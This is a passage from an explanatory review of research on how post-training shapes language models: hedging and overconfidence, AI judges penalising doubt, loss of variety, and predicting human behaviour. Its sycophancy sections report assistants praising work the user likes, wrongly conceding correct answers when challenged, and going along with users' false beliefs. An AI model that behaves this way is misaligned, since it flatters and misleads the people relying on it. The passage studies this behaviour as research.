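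Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, and relied on them 73% of the time. This strategy was reasonable, although Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. About 66% of the answers with strengtheners in those rounds were correct, so relying on one earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points, compared with zero for looking up the answer. The participants lost points because the wording was misleading, and they couldn't have avoided this without knowing the answers.

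The effect persisted after the misleading answers stopped. In the last 30 rounds, when the wording was reliable again, this group made the right choice 86% of the time. A group that had seen five correct answers with weakeners recovered to 98%. Overconfident wording may do more lasting damage than excessive hedging, although each group had only 25 people and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20%.

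Hedges have to appear in the right places to help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first added hedges to only the messages in which the AI system was wrong. Participants' acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages barely changed. They then placed hedges using the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. These hedges did not make participants better at telling correct messages from wrong ones: acceptance fell by 16 points on the errors the system flagged and 18 points on correct messages, and neither drop was statistically significant.

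### How newer models express doubt

Plain wrong answers are still common. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five recent open models, including Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They also asked each question with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best response to many of these incomplete questions is to ask what the user means.

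The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. But they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wording of the answers gave users little warning that a model had guessed what the question was about.

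Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, although only 2% used emphatic wording. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more doubtfully worded one was wrong, you would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

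Post-trained models differ in how much they avoid expressing doubt. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice the rate of the older Gemma 3 27B, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged fewer than 18%. Sadi and colleagues had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't trace the cause of these differences.

A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 80% confident, users could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, then measured confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and calculating the share that did not contradict it. They averaged these scores over all sentences with the same phrase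 to estimate the confidence it represented.

These averages predicted confidence fairly well on similar questions but less well on different ones. For GPT-5, their predictions for individual sentences were off by 0.11 on average within one set of questions and by 0.26 when applied to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. However, the averages for different phrases were close together, so a change from one hedge to another was a poor guide to a model's confidence. Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across subjects, but much of this similarity came from the difference between sentences with and without a hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between subjects fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers excluded sentences without a hedge.

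Small models can fail even when the question makes the uncertainty obvious. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Qwen3-4B answered 300 prompts that justified only a statement of possibility, and in 33 of them it wrongly stated a definite fact. It failed on another 44 without being overconfident, expressing uncertainty and listing the candidates.

Models can also hedge too much. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1, when asked how to make yourself sneeze, gave the correct answer every time but added phrases such as "not completely confident". The models in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which had extra training in how to hedge, were sometimes less decisive than they should have been on questions where their confidence was high. These examples don't show that excessive hedging has become the usual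 problem. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the models hedged only 11% of their correct answers.

### AI judges and doubt

Many preference datasets now contain AI models' judgments, so the way those models treat doubt may affect training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges. Each saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked as correct.

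| Judge | With strengthener | Plain | With weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a weakener, even though the judges were given the reference answer. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct answers that GPT-4 Turbo accepted.

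Expressions of doubt can also reverse a judge's preference between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but adding expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers lowered its win rate to 22.8%. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a similar preference in job interviews, where AI graders gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28.

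The wording barely affected human judges when they had a reference answer. Three groups of three people judged 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% with plain wording, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. The raters who produce training data may still be biased against doubt, because they usually compare answers without a reference and choose the one they prefer. But the result shows that an AI judge can penalise doubt more than a person would on the same task. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore make assistants sound more certain, even if the human raters had little or no bias against doubt.

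## Do raters also teach models to agree and to give typical answers?

Besides a possible dislike of doubt, researchers have proposed that raters may favour answers that agree with the user and text that sounds familiar. Either preference could become a habit in a model without giving it the rater's own error. For example, if flattery leads a rater to believe something false, a model trained to please that rater only has to produce the flattery, without sharing the false belief.

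### Agreeable answers in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right poet when asked.

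To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression predicted the rater's choice from those features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data did.

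Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. The data therefore show a mild preference for agreement. This conclusion depends on GPT-4's ability to judge truth, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right is also correct.

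Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a correction 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no details. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

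Crowd workers also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's conversation and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from persuasive writing than from the pleasure of being agreed with.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

RLHF can turn a mild preference into a strong habit, but the result also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Suppose that the reference model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, and that agreeing answers always score Δ points more than corrections. After training to the optimum,

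odds of agreeing = p / (1 − p) × exp(Δ / β)

If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, Δ is about 0.20, and at β = 0.1 the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. The same preference therefore increases agreement much less when the model already answers consistently.

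Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Training can therefore reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most pairs. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in each of four pairs but only 10% do in a fifth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement are negative and training reduces agreement.

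To find out how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts in which the user was mistaken. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

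This helps explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Mimicry of users' mistakes became rarer when they used the reward model to choose among finished answers, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began.

### Is it more than in the base model?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They separated two things that determine whether a model changes its answer. One is the lead, which is how far the model's answer is ahead of the suggested one in log-odds. The other is the push, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

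the model switches to the suggested answer only if push ≥ lead

When a user's suggestion came before the question, the post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard in most model families. They switched less because post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. For example, if a suggestion has a push of 2, a base model with a lead of 1 can switch, but a post-trained model with a lead of 4 will not.

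The base models already responded more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". But part of their response to the professor wasn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor stating that the answer was B.

The result was different when a user challenged the model in conversation. After the model had answered correctly, the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models that could do this test mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers and 6 to 52% of their most firmly held ones.

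Post-training therefore raised this kind of sycophancy above the base level, but preference training did not always cause the increase. In Tülu 3, sycophancy was most common in the version with only instruction tuning, and preference training with DPO reduced it. In OLMo-2, it increased at every stage.

Yao and colleagues present their results as a way to reconcile earlier studies, but their results still conflict with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that base Llama and Mistral hardly ever switched to a wrong answer after a cue, while the tuned versions often did. Yao and colleagues found more switching in the base models when the suggestion came before the question. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain the conflict, but neither study shows that it does.

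### Sycophancy without a flattered rater

Olmo 3 became more likely to agree with users without any human preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 exam questions it had answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO.

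The DPO data did not explicitly teach this. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, and 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. The preferred answer did not give in to a false claim in any of those 11. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer came from Qwen3 0.6B, regardless of content.

However, the large Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the small model's answers were preferred. DPO makes a model more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, and here the resemblance apparently extended to sycophancy, even though the answers didn't visibly display it.

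Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from a wider mix of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing the answers in that data with those of the two Qwen models more than doubled it. These results suggest why DPO has opposite effects in different models. They don't explain how the large Qwen model became sycophantic, and human feedback could have contributed.

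### Pleasing people or sharing their mistakes

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The rater may find it kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, in which case the model learns a behaviour that exploits the rater's preference for supportive answers. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and think the answer is correct, so the model learns to repeat the rater's mistake.

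The researchers expect sycophancy to be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the beliefs it expresses. They haven't tested this. An experiment in which prompt writers and independent raters both rated answers to the same prompts would show how much shared beliefs contribute to sycophancy.

The poetry test looks more like exploitation. The assistants could identify the poet, so ignorance need not explain why they went along with the user's error. The conversations that Yao and colleagues tested also suggest exploitation. When the user named a different option, the post-trained versions of OLMo-2 abandoned all the correct answers they had held most firmly. Ignorance is a poor explanation for that, although a user's objection can sometimes be a good reason to reconsider.

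People tend to say "yes" in surveys, but Hasan and colleagues describe a test with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions in which models leaned towards "no" in English. A model can therefore be sycophantic towards users without having this human bias.

The word "sycophancy" can suggest a motive that these experiments don't show. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that it historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain. RLHF can train a model to call a dull poem wonderful without the model believing it or having such a motive, because RLHF makes high-scoring text more likely whatever the model represents internally.

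### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like familiar things and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to read. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters therefore favour typical text, and that this makes post-trained models repetitive. When they asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same one about a fork in the road each time.

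They use the log-probability of an answer under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The typicality term sharpens the model's probabilities in the same way as the reward that could explain RLHF's overconfidence, because exp(α × log π_ref(y) / β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The optimum is therefore

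π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last term cancels and only the power remains. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With an exponent of 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. With an exponent of 5, the first joke's probability rises to 97%. Raters can produce this effect with only a slight preference for the familiar joke, even if they don't dislike the others.

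To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Going from one standard deviation below average to one above in relative typicality raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

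Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects raters' good judgment. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in about 54 to 62% of pairs, but that test didn't control for correctness. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgments and another mixes human and AI judgments, so the results don't reflect only human preferences.

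The measured α also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, which would reduce variety only slightly, rather than the 6.7 that comes from using 0.57 directly. The derivation shows that a preference for typical text can make a model repetitive, but the measured value doesn't show that this preference accounts for most of the repetition.

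### Where the variety goes

Tülu 3 allows a rough test because its developers released the intermediate versions. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter models continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning, out of a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned version 20.8% and the version with DPO 10.8%.

Instruction tuning uses no comparisons between answers, yet it accounts for about 25 of the 35 points lost, so any preference among raters for typical text can explain only the later drop. Some of the earlier drop may be harmless, since a base model also scores well for variety when its answers go off topic.

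Other research disagrees about whether instruction tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset.

The model keeps some of its variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO-trained version of Tülu for five poems together with their probabilities, it scored about 30% for variety. This fits the theory's prediction that training makes unusual answers less likely but doesn't erase them.

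A small study of poetry gives more direct evidence about raters' tastes. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people to compare poems by a base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions. The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). In one example, about coffee, the base model wrote about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and morning light.

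Liking familiar poems is a matter of taste, and it becomes an error only when a rater mistakes familiarity for quality or truth. A model can learn to write what such raters like without coming to prefer it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. If that result holds generally, post-training mainly changes what a model writes, not what it rates highly.

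### Choosing at random

Random choice is a good test because people fail at it in known ways. They choose 7 too often when asked for a random number, and they avoid repeats when making up a sequence. West and Potts asked base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each.

The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but they spread their answers much more evenly. Sharpening could produce this difference. If a base model gives 7 a probability of 15% and every other number 8.5%, raising these probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 7 a probability of 63%. But a version with only instruction tuning also overused 7, although less than the others, so preference training can't be the only cause.

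The researchers then asked for ten numbers at once. Ten random draws from these 11 numbers most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. Every tuned model most often produced no repeats, which happens by chance in only about 1 in 650 sequences. Avoiding repeats also makes a sequence use the numbers more evenly. The largest Tülu model's sequences were more even than its base model's, so the tuned model would have scored as more random on a test that only counted how often each number appeared.

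Both patterns resemble human errors, but West and Potts did not test human participants, so the models may avoid repeats more strictly than people do. Other lopsided choices have no established human counterpart. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma 3's answers when it names a city.

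Predictability is a disadvantage in games like rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play it against a program that had access to the probability the model gave each move. A perfectly random player would break even. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap for Meta's tuned version was 50 points. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to people's confidence after success.

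Raters could plausibly teach models to avoid repeats. A rater who thinks random sequences rarely repeat would mark down a sequence with three repeats, and a model trained on that rating would learn the same misconception. Nobody seems to have checked whether raters do this, and the instruction-tuned version already avoided repeats before any preference training. Ratings are a less likely cause of the overuse of 7, because a rater who sees a single answer has little reason to prefer a 7 to a 4. The bias is visible only when the same question is asked many times.

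## Does post-training make models less like people overall?

Framing, omission bias and overconfidence are a small part of what psychologists study. In other experiments, people learn which of two slot machines pays more, divide money with a stranger or decide whether a string of letters is a word. A model could copy several famous biases and still predict people's behavior badly in most of these tasks.

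*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people across this wider range. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a compound word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk", then incorrectly pressed R for "seaplane". A model does well on the second response if it gave a high probability to R, the wrong answer.

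### A small but consistent loss

A model's score is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to people's responses, with the sign reversed so that lower scores are better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, scored 1.557, which is what a model would score if it gave every response a probability of 21%. Some tasks, such as saying which word comes to mind first, have thousands of possible answers, so 21% is not as low as it sounds.

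Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary:

d = (average score after post-training − average score of the base model) / standard deviation

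They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images.

By convention, even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and differ by a d of 0.14, a random score from the better set is better than one from the worse set only 54% of the time. But small differences add up over a session. Suppose the base model scores 0.60 and the post-trained model 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so that d is 0.14. The typical probability of a response falls from 55% to 50%. Over 100 responses, the base model gives the participant's full sequence of choices a probability about 22,000 times higher than the post-trained model does.

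The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved with each generation. The gap grew even though developers now often include instruction data in the training of base models, which should narrow it. However, the largest recent Qwen models have no public base version, so the generations may not cover the same sizes.

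The format of the test could favour base models, because a transcript looks more like ordinary text than like a chat. Binz and colleagues also tried the chat format that post-trained models normally use, but it made these models' predictions worse, especially in Qwen3. The main results come from the plain format. Reasoning models were still at a disadvantage, because the method reads the probability of the next response directly, so they couldn't reason before predicting it.

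### Is it only a loss of randomness?

People are inconsistent, and RLHF makes models' answers less varied. A post-trained model might therefore predict the most common human choice correctly but give it too high a probability. Suppose 60% of participants choose option A. A post-trained model that gives A a probability of 90% scores worse than a base model that gives it 60%. But both models give A the highest probability, so if only their top choice is scored, both are right 60% of the time.

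Binz and colleagues used this to test the explanation by counting how often the model's most likely option was the one the participant chose, on tasks with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models matched participants' choices less often than their base models did. They must sometimes have favoured a different option from the one most people took, so greater certainty can't be the only cause. It could still account for much of the gap. Raising the post-trained models' temperature before scoring them would show how much, but the researchers don't report doing this.

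Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in every area of psychology they examined, especially reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. For reasoning, they suggest that base models may pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites those shortcuts. This explanation is plausible and would mean that post-training removes humanlike errors. But the scores combine participants' right and wrong responses, so they don't show whether the models got worse at predicting the wrong ones.

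Describing the participant made almost no difference to predictions. The description was an interview, placed before the transcript, that gave details such as age, gender, nationality and education. Its effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

### A model trained on human choices

Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, the fine-tuned version of Llama that showed no strong omission bias in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, was trained on Psych-101, which preceded Psych-201 and has data from about 60,000 participants. It was trained to predict what each person did, whether or not the choice was sensible. On tasks outside its training data, its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28, twice the loss that Binz and colleagues found in reasoning models.

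The standard error of that figure is 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The new tasks also came in the same transcript format as the training data, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format. Even so, Centaur makes it hard to argue that fine-tuning must pull a model away from human behaviour. Similarly, in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), models tuned directly on how long people spend reading each word became better at predicting reading times on text not used in the tuning.

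Centaur learned from what people do, while RLHF teaches a model what people like to read. Someone who keeps choosing the worse slot machine would probably not rate an assistant highly for recommending it.

### Single decisions and repeated games

A larger comparison suggests that the effect of post-training depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by having them predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. (This is a different Shapira from the one who studied sycophancy.) In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even when the product is bad.

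The researchers correlated each model's predicted probabilities with people's choices and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out pairs in which either model rarely gave a usable answer or both predicted people poorly. They also tested the models on games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
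|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Simple games, 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model predicted people better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted them better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4.

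Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. People often do roughly that in games played once, where their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with it, compared with 0.28 for the base models. In longer games, people also punish unfair offers and respond to how the other player has treated them, which theories of ideal play describe less well.

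Post-trained models may also make less use of a participant's earlier choices. A base model has learned to continue whatever pattern a text contains, so it may predict a fourth rejection after a player has rejected three low offers. A post-trained model has learned to give a good answer to the latest message. This would help explain the results of Binz and colleagues, because almost every response in Psych-201 follows earlier responses by the same person.

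It might also explain why the two studies disagree about single decisions. Binz and colleagues found losses in risky choices and economic games too, and Psych-201 includes the collection of one-round games on which Shapira and colleagues found that post-training helped. But Psych-201 presents each game within one person's session, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented games separately and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose each option. Binz and colleagues report averages for whole areas of psychology, so their result for this collection could also differ from the average.

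The models' failure in the longer games wasn't a simple misunderstanding of the task. When the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, the base model still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Asking the models to imagine a selfish player barely changed the result (100 to 6). However, all the people in the longer games were playing against language models, although they didn't know this for certain, and they might have treated human opponents differently.

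### Reading and grammar

Psychologists have long used language models to study reading. A word's surprisal measures how unexpected it is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal, which rises as a word's probability falls. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) predicted reading times from each word's length and frequency, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added surprisal from a language model. They also tried two measures of the model's uncertainty about the next word.

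Their results are often cited as evidence that tuning makes models less humanlike, but the direct comparisons are mixed. Across all the measures and two sets of reading data, the tuned model did better than its base model in 15 of 34 comparisons and worse in 19. The tuned versions of Falcon, an open model family, did better in 9 of 12, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models did worse in all four. The Falcon models had only instruction tuning, so Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF may hurt results on these measures more than instruction tuning does. But the families differ in many other ways.

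The clearest evidence against tuning is that tuned models usually predict reading times worse than would be expected of base models with the same accuracy on text. Among base models, those that predict text better tend to predict reading times worse. The smallest GPT-2 model predicted reading times much better than Llama 2 70B. A large model may easily predict a rare name that makes a human reader pause. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that mainstream models have become less useful for studying human prediction for this kind of reason. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so it should also make the model better at predicting reading times. But the tuned models fell below the base models' trend in 32 of 34 cases, losing accuracy on text without the usual gain in resemblance to readers.

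A study of grammar found the opposite. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared the original GPT-3, an instruction-tuned version and a version with RLHF on three language tasks. The RLHF version was the most humanlike, including in its errors, and it was less certain about questions that people disagreed on.

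In one of the tasks, the participant reads the start of a sentence, such as "The dog with the cats", and continues it with "is" or "are". People make the most mistakes when a plural noun follows a singular subject, as in this example. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) reports that the original GPT-3 did very well on these sentences. It made more mistakes on sentences such as "The dogs who ate the cakes", which people find easy. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation between its accuracy and people's was −0.04.

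The base model may have done badly because its prompt closely followed the instructions given to participants. Base models are poor at following instructions, so RLHF may have made the model better at the task without making its knowledge of language more humanlike. Psych-201 avoids much of this problem because a transcript shows the model how the participant has been responding. That could explain why Binz and colleagues found one of their largest losses in psycholinguistics, where Contreras Kallens and colleagues had found an improvement. The grammar study also tested only one old model family.

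### Errors that disappeared

As assistants have improved, they have made some well-known human errors less often. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, how long does it take to fill half the cave? Many people answer 30 days, but the cave is half full on day 59. The table shows the results for 150 such puzzles.

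| Respondent | Tempting wrong answer | Correct | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

The earliest models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting one, such as "about 10 days". More capable models understood the puzzles well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and later ones solved them. The same thing happened with questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, but ChatGPT-4 gave the right response to 88% of the questions.

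The ChatGPT models usually worked through the puzzles step by step, but that doesn't fully explain their success. When the researchers told them to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

Davinci-003 had already been through RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, so this study doesn't show that RLHF removes human errors, although it is sometimes used to argue that. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning davinci-003 further for chat. The drop from 80% to 15% therefore came from a change in post-training, or from something else that OpenAI changed at the same time. The new training data may have included similar puzzles. A few examples can be enough to improve accuracy, since davinci-003's accuracy on one type of puzzle rose from 12% to 92%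 after it saw seven solved ones.

The errors that remained in chat models were often not human ones. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested several chat models on classic reasoning problems. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses. Most of the models' wrong answers had some other cause.

### Preferences and beliefs

The models from 2023 and 2024 that Bini and colleagues tested shifted towards humanlike answers about preferences and rational answers about beliefs. Size seems to matter separately from age. Claude 3 Haiku gave humanlike answers to three of the six preference questions, compared with four for the much larger Claude 3 Opus. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five of ten questions correctly, while its larger counterpart answered all ten correctly.

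In one of the preference questions, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In a second version, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. In both versions, you choose between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

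For beliefs, Bini and colleagues also used a forecasting task. The model sees a series of numbers produced by the formula

x(t) = μ + ρ × x(t−1) + random noise

and predicts the next ones. The value of ρ determines how long the effect of an unusual number lasts. If ρ is 0.5 and the latest number is 10 above average, the best forecast is 5 above average. People behave as though ρ were higher than it is, so they might forecast 8 above average. The small models, including GPT-4o, made the same mistake, but the larger models' forecasts were close to correct. When the models had to decide how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart, the larger ones were more humanlike, because eye-catching features of the chart influenced them more.

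Bini and colleagues also conjecture that more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answer to belief questions. A simpler explanation fits the results too. Belief questions and puzzles like the one about the bats have right answers, which developers can train on, while a question about whether to take $500 or gamble has none, so there is less pressure on models to change how they answer it. But the study didn't test base models, so it doesn't compare answers before and after post-training.

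### Reasoning models

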